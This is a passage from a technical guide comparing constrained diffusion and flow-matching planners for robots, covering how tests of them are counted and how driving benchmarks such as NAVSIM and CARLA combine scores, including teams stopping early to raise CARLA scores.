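| Classifier guidance | Follows a gradient away from the obstacles | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SafeDiffuser | Controls how each state moves during denoising | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Flow matching | None | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| SAD-Flower | Controls states, actions and dynamics together | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.69 |

Guidance cut the violation from 0.43 to 0.27, but it raised V about sevenfold and lowered return by about 70%. Even the safety gain is uncertain, because both violation figures have standard deviations of nearly 0.4. In a smaller maze, guidance raised the violation from 0.04 to 0.51.

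SAD-Flower's return of 1.69 is doubtful because two other tables in the same paper give 1.42 for the same planner and maze, which is about the same as flow matching without any correction. The results therefore support the claim that SAD-Flower's correction did not reduce return much here, but not that it raised return.

### Truncation

Truncation replaces any forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. If a robot's torso can't go above 1.6 metres and the plan puts it at 1.7, truncation changes the 1.7 to 1.6.

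This works only if it is clear which number to change. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, tested a roof limit that becomes stricter as the robot rises faster:

z + φ × v_z ≤ z_roof

where z is the height of the robot's head, v_z its upward speed and φ a positive constant. A plan that breaks this limit could satisfy it with a lower height, a lower speed or some of both, and truncation has no rule for choosing. In their maze tests, truncation moved plans to the edge of an elliptical obstacle but left them deep inside one with squarer corners.

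Truncation also changes the planned height but not the forces that produce it, so a robot that executes the original actions will still rise to 1.7 metres.

### Gradient guidance

Guidance can also steer a plan away from violations, using the gradient of a penalty instead of the gradient of predicted return. The learned model pulls the plan towards the recordings, so the plan settles where the two effects balance.

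Suppose the model favours a point 1 metre inside an obstacle. Let y be the point's depth and w the weight of the penalty, and suppose the planner minimises:

½ × (y − 1)² + ½ × w × y²

The minimum is at y = 1 / (1 + w), so the point settles 50 centimetres inside the obstacle if w is 1, 10 centimetres inside if it is 9 and 1 centimetre inside if it is 99. No finite weight puts the minimum outside the obstacle. A large weight can also make the steps overshoot. With w at 99 and a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the point 9.9 metres, which puts it 8.9 metres outside the obstacle.

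*Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) reports that guidance for a simulated robot arm often left part of a plan in the forbidden region or pushed the plan far away from it. Only 9% of runs with guidance reached the goal without a violation, compared with 7% for Diffuser without guidance.

The best weight also depends on the constraint. In *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticise planners that steer towards reward and safety in the same way, because a developer may have to adjust the balance for each cost limit. Like SDGD, their planner gives the network the limit as an input and uses a gradient only for reward. It needs one setting for all limits.

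The damage guidance did in the maze doesn't seem specific to one study. Xiao and colleagues found that guidance lowered return from 1.598 to 0.384 and still left plans deep inside both obstacles. Huang and colleagues also tested CoBL-Diffusion, which uses guidance but generates only actions. Its V was 0.00, as expected when the states follow from the actions, and its safety violation was only 0.01. But its return was 0.15, so its plans avoided the obstacles and obeyed the physics but did the task badly.

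### Projection

Projection replaces a plan with the closest one that meets the constraints it includes. If those constraints cover only which states are permitted, projection can move each state separately without accounting for how the machine gets from one to the next.

In 2024, Römer, Brunke and colleagues proposed a projection of this kind in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Trajectory-Level Diffusion Models*. After each denoising step, their planner moved any forbidden state or action to the edge of the permitted set. They warned that projecting a finished plan could easily make it dynamically infeasible, but expected alternating projection with denoising to avoid this.

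DPCC, the planner that Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig introduced later that year, includes the dynamics in the projection. Given a plan τ, it looks for the plan τ̃ with states s̃(k) and actions ã(k) that solves:

minimise ‖τ̃ − τ‖² subject to s̃(k) ∈ S, ã(k) ∈ A and s̃(k + 1) = f(s̃(k), ã(k))

S and A are the permitted states and actions, and f is a model of the dynamics. If an obstacle forces one state to move, the solver also has to adjust the neighbouring states and the actions that connect them.

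The team compared these methods on a task in which the tip of a robot arm has to pass six obstacles and reach a line. The test added new forbidden areas in three layouts, and only 4% to 10% of the recorded demonstrations avoided them. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation, both with a safety margin of 2.5 centimetres and with no margin.

| Method | Without margin | With margin |
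|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 7% | not tested |
| Guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Projection that ignores the dynamics | 7% | 7% |
| Projection after the last denoising step only | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

Projection that ignores the dynamics did no better than plain Diffuser. Römer and colleagues explain that denoising could not repair the inconsistencies the projection created. The robot executes only the first planned action, so moving the later states may also have done little to change its path.

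The margin made a larger difference than the timing of the projection. A single projection at the end did almost as well as DPCC once it had a margin, although its runs took 79 steps on average instead of 69.

Plain Diffuser satisfied the new constraints 7% of the time, about as often as the demonstrations did. A planner that imitates demonstrations probably satisfies a new constraint about as often as they do, so a tester can estimate that rate from the demonstrations before running the planner.

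#### Why a margin helps

If the next state never differs from the predicted one by more than γ, the planner can keep the actual state inside the permitted set by shrinking that set by γ on every side and planning within the smaller set. The same argument applies after each replan, so the whole run is safe.

The argument assumes that a plan exists within the smaller set at every step and that γ is an upper limit. Römer and colleagues estimated γ from 100 runs without constraints, so a larger error could still occur. They also tested a dynamics model whose time step was four times too short or four times too long. The success rate fell from 98% to 86% with the short step and 77% with the long one, still far better than projection without a model.

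The newer method in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) avoids violations without projecting plans at run time. In the hardest layout without a margin, it succeeded in 74% of runs, compared with 46% and 56% for two versions of DPCC. With the 2.5-centimetre margin, it succeeded in 90%, compared with 100% and 94% for the same two versions. A tester who compares planners with different margins may therefore be measuring the effect of the margins.

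#### When to project

Early in denoising, a plan is mostly random numbers. Bouvier and colleagues compared three projection schedules for DDAT on the simulated Hopper: projecting at every denoising step, projecting only after the last step, and gradually introducing projection once little noise remained.

When projection began at the start, nearly 90% of the Hoppers had fallen by step 150, compared with about 20% under the other two schedules. The admissibility errors were about the same in all three cases, so projecting early made the robot fall more often without making its plans more feasible. This is probably because projecting random numbers produces a random but physically possible motion, and most random motions of a one-legged robot end in a fall.

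DDAT's state-by-state projection also doesn't account for how each correction affects later states. In one example, the model generated a Hopper trajectory that closely matched a real recording, but projection made it diverge. To limit this, Bouvier and colleagues pull each corrected state towards the unprojected plan. In the transition between no projection and full projection, the planner also leaves randomly chosen states uncorrected, which stops errors from building up along the whole plan.

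DPCC projects from the first denoising step and still did well with the robot arm. But the arm's tip moves in a plane and can't fall over, each plan covers only eight time steps, and the solver adjusts all eight together. When Huang and colleagues ran DPCC on Hopper, its best version had a return of 0.65, compared with 0.93 for SAD-Flower. They suspect that DPCC started projecting too early.

DPCC's plans also broke the height limit, by 0.01 to 0.02. That should be impossible, because the projection used a limit of 1.5 to keep the torso below 1.6. The solver may sometimes have stopped without finding a valid plan. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in planners that pass a diffusion plan to an optimiser, where a poor starting plan can prevent the optimiser from reaching a safe solution. Their planner first guides the plan towards safe states and the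 goal, and then optimises it at each denoising step.

### Barrier functions and local traps

A barrier function b is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in forbidden states. It has the opposite sign to h, the signed distance used earlier to measure violation depth. A controller can keep a machine safe by enforcing:

db/dt ≥ −α × b

where α is a positive constant. PC-Diffuser's speed rule for cars has the same form, with the clearance in place of b.

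SafeDiffuser applies the condition while it generates a plan, controlling how the planned states change as the planner removes noise. Time t therefore measures progress in denoising, and the condition does not involve the machine's dynamics.

The initial noise puts many planned states inside obstacles. If db/dt equals −αb, a state that starts inside an obstacle at b = −1 moves towards the boundary but never reaches it, because b(t) = −e^(−αt). The basic version of SafeDiffuser therefore uses a small positive target for b. With a target of 0.01 and α = 1, the state crosses the boundary at t ≈ 4.6, when 1.01 × e^(−t) falls to 0.01.

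At each denoising step, the planner looks for the smallest change to the learned movement that satisfies the condition. This is a quadratic program (an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints), which computers can solve efficiently.

#### How a correction breaks the path

Suppose the point mass's plan contains positions every quarter of a second, and the mass moves at 2 metres per second along a line just above the pillar's centre. Moving each position to the nearest point on the pillar's edge gives:

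| Original position | Corrected position | Distance from the previous corrected position |
|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 0.1) | (3.81, 0.12) | – |
| (4.5, 0.1) | (3.82, 0.24) | 0.12 m |
| (5.0, 0.1) | (5.00, 1.20) | 1.52 m |
| (5.5, 0.1) | (6.18, 0.24) | 1.52 m |
| (6.0, 0.1) | (6.19, 0.12) | 0.12 m |

Every corrected position is on the edge, but the plan now jumps 1.52 metres in a quarter of a second, which requires a speed of about 6 metres per second. The straight line between the second and third positions also passes 27 centimetres inside the pillar.

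Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. They say a plan has one if a state lies exactly on the boundary and is farther than a chosen threshold from the state before it. To prevent traps, their second version of SafeDiffuser relaxes the barrier condition until the last ten denoising steps. A third version starts with a tiny forbidden region and enlarges it as denoising proceeds.

They tested all three in a maze with two added obstacles:

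| Planner | Trap rate | Rate with at least two trapped points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | not reported | not reported | 1.598 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% | 100% | 1.519 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 46% | 17% | 1.557 |
| SafeDiffuser, growing region | 47% | 21% | 1.543 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed, correcting only the last ten steps | 39% | 8% | 1.527 |

The paper lists the relaxed and growing-region versions as free of local traps, but well over a third of the tests still had one. Return hardly reflects these traps, since the basic version had one in every test and its return was only 5% below Diffuser's. These are closed-loop returns, and a controller can often steer towards a later position after a jump.

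The safety results probably describe the plans rather than the executed motion. For the basic and relaxed versions, the smallest value of b over 100 tests was exactly 0.010, the target used during denoising. Executed motion would be unlikely to match that target so closely. Jang and colleagues' Hopper test showed that safe plans from SafeDiffuser don't guarantee safe runs.

A trap can also occur away from an obstacle. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) shows a path that breaks because the barrier correction was too strong or came too early, even though the points beside the gap are not on the boundary. It therefore counts any sufficiently large jump as a trap. A tester can find both kinds of trap by checking the largest one-step residual, because no permitted action would produce the jump.

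Corrections can also make a plan violate constraints they don't enforce. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (2026) reruns ten diffusion planners on the SafeDiffuser maze task. It notes that the planners explicitly avoid only the added obstacles and rely on the learned model to stay within the maze. If a correction moves a position off an obstacle and into a wall, a safety score that checks only the added obstacles will miss the violation.

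### Controlling all three requirements together

SAD-Flower tries to prevent these side effects by correcting states, actions and dynamics in the same calculation. It adds a correction u to the flow-matching equation:

dτ/dt = v(τ, t) + u

Until a chosen time T₀, u is zero and the plan takes shape without interference. From T₀ to t = 1, SAD-Flower solves this problem at each step:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to

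- db/dt ≥ −φ(t) × b for every planned state after the first
- db/dt ≥ −φ(t) × b for every planned action
- dV/dt ≤ −φ(t) × V for the plan as a whole

Each state and action has its own barrier function b. The last line is a Lyapunov condition, which forces a non-negative quantity, here the dynamics error V, to shrink towards zero. If the planner moves only one position off the pillar, V rises, so the correction also has to change the neighbouring positions, velocities and accelerations.

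For a given τ, each rate of change depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program even when the dynamics are nonlinear. DPCC's projection has to satisfy the nonlinear dynamics directly, which takes a slower kind of optimisation.

The function φ(t) = c / (1 − t)² makes the conditions increasingly strict as generation nears its end. If the last condition holds with equality, the remaining share of the original error is:

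exp(−c × (1 / (1 − t) − 1 / (1 − T₀)))

With c = 0.5 and T₀ = 0.5, about 1.8% of the error remains at t = 0.9 and practically none at t = 0.99.

A computer has to divide this process into steps, so V was 0.01 in the maze instead of zero. The plans jittered slightly with 25 steps and were almost fully consistent with about 100. Starting the correction later raised return in the maze and increased V a little, which fits Bouvier and colleagues' finding about early projection.

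Huang and colleagues also removed the Lyapunov condition and kept the barriers. The planned actions then sometimes failed to produce the planned states, and safety violations and local traps returned.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that the finished plan is safe, admissible and dynamically consistent if the quadratic program has a solution at every moment from T₀ to 1. They argue that exceptions should be confined to isolated plans, and they report that the program always had a solution in their experiments.

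But whether the program has a solution also depends on where the machine starts. For example, the point mass has no plan that meets all three requirements from its infeasible state at (3, 0). The theorem guarantees a plan that meets them if the program has a solution throughout, so the program must have no solution at some point, whatever noise the planner starts with.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it limits what a perfect test score means. If every test starts where a good plan exists, the results don't show what the planner does when there is none. It might stop, relax a constraint or return an unfinished plan. A tester should include some infeasible starting states and record which of these happens.

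The guarantee also covers only the plan and depends on the dynamics model. If the model is learned, its errors can make the machine cross the boundary, as happened in the tests with very little training data. Huang and colleagues suggest stricter barrier conditions or a safety margin for this case.

### When the limit conflicts with the task

The added maze obstacles left a free route to the goal, so avoiding them didn't have to cost much return. Hopper is different, because it earns reward for moving forwards and does so by jumping. Huang and colleagues lowered the height limit on its torso from 1.6 to 1.4 and then to 1.25:

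| Height limit | Diffuser: violation | Return | SafeDiffuser: violation | Return | SAD-Flower: violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Diffuser ignores the limit, so its return stays at 1.06 while its violation grows. SAD-Flower keeps the violation at zero, but its return falls by more than 80%. Someone who looked only at return would choose Diffuser at every limit and see no sign that the limit had changed.

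SAD-Flower's low return may be due to the height limit rather than bad planning. The torso starts at a height of about 1.25 in the standard Hopper task, so the lowest limit leaves almost no room to jump. A robot that obeys it may be unable to earn much more than 0.17. To check, a tester could train a separate policy by trial and error under the same limit and compare its return with SAD-Flower's.

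Huang and colleagues write that SAD-Flower's returns are generally at least as high as those of other planners that enforce state limits. At 1.4, however, its return was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for SafeDiffuser, 0.39 for truncation and 0.32 for guidance. Those three had violations of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04 respectively, so their higher returns may have come partly from breaking the limit.

#### Problems in the height results

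Some of the increases in violation can't be right if each planner was tested with the same plans throughout. Lowering the limit by 0.20 can add at most 0.20 to the violation of an unchanged plan, but Diffuser's violation rose by 0.27. Flow matching's rose from 0.11 to 1.24 and then to 2.10, although the limit moved by only 0.35 in total.

A different unit of height would not explain Diffuser's figures. As the limit falls, more plans exceed it, so each centimetre it drops should raise the average violation by at least as much as the previous one. Diffuser's violation rose by 0.27 over the first 20 centimetres but by only 0.12 over the next 15. Flow matching also ignores the limit, yet its V fell from 0.23 to 0.01, so its plans must have changed between the tests for some other reason.

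At the lowest limit, truncation and SafeDiffuser have identical results on every measure, including standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. Truncation's violation of 0.05 at a limit of 1.6 is odd, because a truncated height can't exceed the limit. The paper also gives two conflicting action limits for the maze.

This casts little doubt on the broad pattern. An unconstrained planner should break a stricter height limit more often, and a planner that obeys the limit should jump less. But the violation figures are too unreliable to show how much worse one planner is than another.

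#### The cost also depends on the original planner

In Huang and colleagues' Hopper test at the 1.6 limit, SafeDiffuser's return was half of Diffuser's. Xiao and colleagues found almost no loss in their own experiments, where two versions of SafeDiffuser had returns of 0.430 and 0.464 and Diffuser had 0.455. Their Diffuser earned less than half as much as Diffuser did in Huang and colleagues' test, so it may have jumped less, and enforcing the limit may therefore have reduced the return less.

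The choice of recordings has a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues trained the planners on recordings from a partly trained policy, Diffuser's return was only 0.44 and SafeDiffuser's was 0.45. Starting with a weak planner can make a constraint appear to have almost no effect on return.

#### Tasks where safety costs little

In a block-stacking task, Huang and colleagues reduced the permitted range of a robot arm's joints by 10%. Diffuser broke the new limits by 0.23 and had a return of 0.46, while SAD-Flower had no violation and a return of 0.45. For the Adroit hand, SAD-Flower eliminated a violation of 2.53 and had a return of 1.05, compared with Diffuser's 1.04.

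Enforcing a constraint can even increase the reward. In Xiao and colleagues' version of block stacking, the basic SafeDiffuser raised it from 0.650 to 0.925. They suggest that obeying the joint limits prevented collisions that would have disrupted the task.

Before testing a planner, a tester can check the recorded runs for a conflict between return and the new limit. If the runs that satisfy the limit have about the same return as the others, enforcing it need not lower return much. If their return is far lower, enforcing the limit is likely to lower return. If no run satisfies the limit, the recordings can't show what return is possible within it.

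### Generating plans until one passes

Rejection sampling discards the plans in a batch that break a constraint and leaves the others unchanged. This avoids the side effects of correcting a plan, but it works only if the batch contains an acceptable plan.

If 7% of plans satisfy a new constraint, and each plan passes or fails independently, a batch of 64 has about a 1% chance of containing no passing plan. A machine that replans 300 times, with a new batch each time, has about a 95% chance of getting at least one such batch. If only 0.1% of plans pass, about 94% of batches contain no passing plan.

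Rejection had mixed effects on the safety and return of Huang and colleagues' flow-matching plans:

| Task | Violation without rejection | Return | Violation with rejection | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (large) | 0.37 | 1.43 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

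Rejection usually reduced constraint violation but never eliminated it, so some batches must have contained no safe plan. On Hopper it also halved the return, probably because the safest candidates were those that jumped least. On the medium-expert data, it halved the return without making the plans safer.

The problem is worse for dynamic consistency, because a generated plan almost never satisfies the dynamics exactly. A tester has to allow some error, and how much they allow determines how many plans pass. Rejection may still be useful when most plans are acceptable, because it can remove the occasional bad one without altering the others.

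### Computing time

Enforcing constraints also takes time. In the SafeDiffuser maze tests, Diffuser needed 0.006 seconds for each denoising step. Solving the quadratic program raised this to 0.106 seconds, or about 27 seconds for a plan that takes 256 denoising steps. Xiao and colleagues cut the time to 0.007 seconds per step with a formula that considers only the two constraints closest to violation.

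Correcting fewer denoising steps also saves time. Correcting only the last step could leave violations, but correcting at least three was enough in the maze. The experiments used ten to be safe, which reduced the average time to 0.011 seconds per step.

Huang and colleagues report times of 4.24 seconds for DPCC and 0.06 seconds for SAD-Flower on Hopper, which makes SAD-Flower about 70 times faster. Another table in the same paper gives SAD-Flower's time as 0.14 seconds, which would make it about 30 times faster.

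Huang and colleagues describe the difference between these times as computation per sampling step, and a plan needs many steps. With 100 sampling steps at 0.06 seconds each, SAD-Flower could take up to 6 seconds to produce one plan. They present it as a planning method and say it may need to be faster for systems with strict real-time requirements.

DPCC is not always slow. On the robot-arm task, Römer and colleagues needed about 0.08 seconds per decision, including all 20 denoising steps, but they had a newer graphics card and each eight-step plan contained only 48 numbers. A tester should therefore measure the full time from observation to action on the intended machine, including cases where the solver is slow or finds no answer.

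## Comparing planners and reaching a verdict

An evaluator who has tested several planners has a set of results for each, such as return, violation rate, action excess and dynamics error. Some of the zeros may come from too few runs to mean much. The evaluator also needs a rule for choosing a planner from these results, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### How much a clean test shows

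Suppose a planner violates a constraint in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest violation rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this p the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. Sixty clean runs give a bound of about 5%, and 500 give 0.6%. Getting it down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The bound is higher if some runs contain a violation:

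| Runs with a violation | Bound after 60 runs | After 500 runs | After 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 1.3% | 0.21% |

If the highest acceptable violation rate is 1%, the evaluator should call the result for a planner with 60 clean runs undecided and continue testing. Another 240 clean runs would bring the upper bound on the planner's violation rate down to 1%.

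The runs also have to differ. If the planner and the simulator are both deterministic, 60 runs from the same starting state are one run repeated 60 times. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so violation-free runs in an empty warehouse are no evidence about a crowded one.

Comparing two planners can take even more runs. An evaluator needs about 2,300 runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

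#### Three training runs of 20 episodes

For each cost limit, the DSRL protocol evaluates three trained policies on 20 runs each. The 20 runs of one policy share its faults, so the 60 runs are not independent trials of the method. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a policy that always violates the constraint, and the rest produce one that never does. All three policies would be safe with probability 0.7³, so about 34% of such tests would show no violations in 60 evaluation runs, even though the method produces an unsafe policy 30% of the time.

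Someone who plans to use one particular policy can treat its 20 runs as independent trials. Even if none of them violates a constraint, the 95% upper bound on the policy's violation rate is still 14%. For judging the training method, the sample is the three policies. If all three are good, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad policies the method produces is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

Usually a policy's runs are partly alike. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same policy and m is the number of runs per policy, n runs carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

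n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 60 runs, 20 per policy, and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between runs of the same policy, the effective sample size is 60 / 2.9, or about 21. If ρ is 1, it is 3, the number of policies. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no violations, so they should report the number of policies and the result for each one.

#### What "0.00 ± 0.00" can conceal

Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.00 ± 0.00 for FOCAL on four speed-limit tasks, where each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost and the cost limit is 10. Each entry averages 60 runs. If two of those runs each contained one violating step, the mean cost would be 2/60 and the normalised cost 0.0033, which rounds to 0.00. If the two runs came from different policies, the standard deviation would be 0.003, which also rounds to 0.00. So the entry is compatible with violations in two of the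 60 runs, and with a true violation rate of up to about 10%.

Looser limits can hide more violating steps. With a limit of 80, the highest in the 2023 DSRL protocol, 23 of the 60 runs could each contain a violating step and the entry could still be 0.00 ± 0.00. An evaluator can avoid this by printing the number of runs with a violating step, such as "0 of 60 runs".

### Four rules and four planners

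Suppose an evaluator tests four planners and gets the results below. Each planner gets the same results on every run, so its averages match its individual runs. Cost is the number of violations per run, and the budget is 2. The playback gap is the greatest distance between the plan and the motion its actions produce. Planner D stops halfway through the task.

| Planner | Return | Cost | Playback gap |
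|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 0.30 m |
| B | 90 | 2 | 0.50 m |
| C | 80 | 2 | 0.05 m |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0.20 m |

The evaluator could choose between them in four ways:

- **Gate:** discard every planner over budget, then take the highest return.
- **Pareto front:** keep each planner unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on one.
- **Weighted sum:** subtract λ points from the return for each violation.
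- **Product:** multiply the return by a factor below 1 for each violation.

Applied to return and cost alone, the rules give:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, budget 2 | fails | 90 | 80 | 50 | B |
| Pareto front | on it | on it | off it | on it | A, B or D |
| Weighted sum, λ = 3 | 88 | 84 | 74 | 50 | A |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 | B |
| Weighted sum, λ = 25 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 50 | D |
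| Product, factor 0.8 | 41.0 | 57.6 | 51.2 | 50 | B |
| Product, factor 0.6 | 13.0 | 32.4 | 28.8 | 50 | D |

The weighted sum selects A when λ is below 5, B when λ is between 5 and 20, and D when λ is above 20. The product switches from B to D when the factor falls below about 0.75. Someone who prefers a particular planner can therefore usually find a setting that favours it, so the evaluator should choose the rule and its settings before seeing any results.

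C doesn't win under any of these settings because B has the same cost and a higher return. But B's plans are half a metre away from the motion their actions produce. If the evaluator adds a second gate that rejects gaps above 0.10 metres, only C passes. Adding the gap to the Pareto comparison puts all four planners on the front, because C has the smallest gap. The front tends to exclude fewer planners as the evaluator adds measures. It is useful for discarding dominated planners, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

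#### The DSRL rule

Liu and colleagues judge the best method on a task to be the one with the highest return among those that stay within budget. They list four criteria in order of importance: obeying the safety limit, earning reward within it, coping with new conditions, and resisting misleading training data. Their main results cover the first two.

A gate suits a limit that someone has a reason to enforce, because a high return cannot make up for a violation. A gate can also reject every planner, which is sometimes the right answer, whereas a weighted sum or a product always ranks one planner first.

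The drawback is the sharp cutoff at the cost limit. On the DSRL task CarGoal2, BEAR-Lag had a return of 0.28 and a cost of 1.01, so it failed. COptiDICE had a return of 0.25 and a cost of 0.91, which made it the best safe method. Another set of runs might easily have reversed the verdicts. The rule also treats costs of 0.05 and 0.95 as equally good because both are below the limit, which encourages developers to use up the whole budget.

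The result also depends on whether the gate applies to a planner's average over its training runs or to each trained policy. On CarGoal2, the average of FOCAL's three runs passes, but at least one of the three policies fails.

An evaluator can also combine rules. Yuan Lu and colleagues do this for single plans in SAGE, which applies an energy gate and then a weighted sum. For whole planners, an evaluator might gate on collisions and motor limits and use a Pareto front for return and comfort.

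### How driving benchmarks combine their measures

Most public tests of automated driving multiply a planner's component scores together, because the designers wanted a collision to count for more than a slow journey. Hundreds of teams have tried to raise their scores on these tests, so the tests' history shows how a multiplied score can go wrong.

#### nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan scores the proposed trajectory in the first of its three challenges and the trajectory actually driven in the other two. For driven trajectories, the score in each scenario is:

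score = collisions × road area × direction × moving at all × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Each component lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is best. The components before the bracket are penalties, and a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The time-to-collision component depends on how soon the car would hit something if it kept its speed and heading.

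*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark for planners that see through cameras and other sensors. The planner looks at a recorded scene once and proposes four seconds of driving. A simulated controller then follows that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score has fewer parts:

score = collisions × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

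Hitting a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian sets the collision component to 0, and hitting a static object sets it to 0.5. The score excludes some collisions that aren't the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. The score also omits nuPlan's penalty for hardly moving. Under the formula, a car that starts stationary and stays there can score 7/12, or 58 out of 100, if it has no near misses.

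The first problem with this score came from the choice of scenes. A trivial program that keeps the car's current speed and heading, without looking at the road, scored 79 on the full collection of recordings because most ordinary driving is straight and steady. Human drivers scored 91. *NAVSIM* removed the scenes where the program scored above 80 and those where the human scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, with the same formula, the program scored 22 and the humans 95. An evaluator can run the same check on any test by including a planner that is too simple to deserve a good score.

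Another weakness was what the score left out. A plan could pass a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road without a direct penalty. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that its score does not cover traffic lights and stop signs, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that driving direction had no weight in it. The second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, adds penalties for both direction and traffic lights:

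score = collisions × road area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort with past motion + 2 × comfort between plans) / 16

Adding penalties makes it more likely that a planner will be penalised for good driving. For example, a car may have to enter the opposite lane to pass a parked lorry, or an error in the map can make a legal manoeuvre look illegal. Cao and colleagues therefore cancel a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in that scene. This seems sensible for the parked lorry, but it also means a planner isn't penalised for running a red light if the human driver ran it too.

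The official evaluator that applied this exemption needed a correction. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that the corrected version recalculates both the penalties and the weighted average after applying the exemption. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from the earlier version with an asterisk. Anyone comparing two papers' scores therefore has to check which version each one used.

#### Averages that don't multiply

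NAVSIM calculates the product for each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against rebuilding the score from the component averages that papers also publish. For TransFuser, one of the planners in the original NAVSIM tests, multiplying those averages gives 80.1, but its actual score was 84.0.

Planners with the same component averages can have different overall scores, because faults can occur together in one scene or separately. Suppose either hitting a car or leaving the road reduces a scene's score to 0, and two planners each drive two scenes, otherwise perfectly. The first planner hits a car and leaves the road in the same scene, so it scores 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. The second hits a car in one scene and leaves the road in the other, so it averages 0. Both average 0.5 for collisions and 0.5 for staying on the road. Component averages alone don't show whether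 faults occurred together, so evaluators should publish the results for each scene.

#### How well the score predicts driving

A NAVSIM plan is open loop, so the score doesn't show whether the car could recover from its own errors. The second version of NAVSIM adds a stage in which the planner makes new plans from positions where the car might be after four seconds. A rendering program creates the views from these positions before the test, and the views closest to where the first plan ended count most. The final score is the first stage's score times the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

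Cao and colleagues compared this with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89 with both stages and 0.83 with one. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and comfort between plans, which nuPlan doesn't support in closed loop, so the correlation doesn't test those additions. The planners also ranged from programs that hold a constant speed to some of the strongest in nuPlan, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The score may be much less reliable for ranking two good planners.

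Results may not carry over to other driving tests. *Driving on Memory* (2026) examined NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive and found that they require very different amounts of interaction with other traffic.

#### The CARLA leaderboard

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Cars follow routes of several kilometres with many hazards, and each route's score is the percentage completed times a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the factor by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, each collision with a static object by 0.65, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8.

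Completion grows steadily with distance, but repeated multiplication makes the penalty factor shrink exponentially. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what follows. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and I the factor by which an average kilometre's violations multiply the score. After d kilometres, the expected score is roughly:

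score = 100 × (d / L) × I^d

This is highest at d = −1 / ln I. For their own car, I was about 0.43, so the best distance was 1.18 kilometres of a route of more than ten. They programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres and compared it with the same car driving on:

| | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

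Stopping raised the score more than fivefold, although the car drove no better and covered about a sixth of the distance. The same flaw made planner D win under the product rule.

Zimmerlin and colleagues, whose entry came second in the 2024 competition, concluded that all the leading entries stopped early, deliberately or in effect. None had completed more than 18.1% of its routes. Low completion alone is weak evidence of intent, since a car that gets stuck also ends its route early. But the CARLA team later confirmed that participants had discovered the strategy of stopping early and were looking for the best moment to do it.

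In March 2025 CARLA changed the penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new factor:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of c × number of violations)

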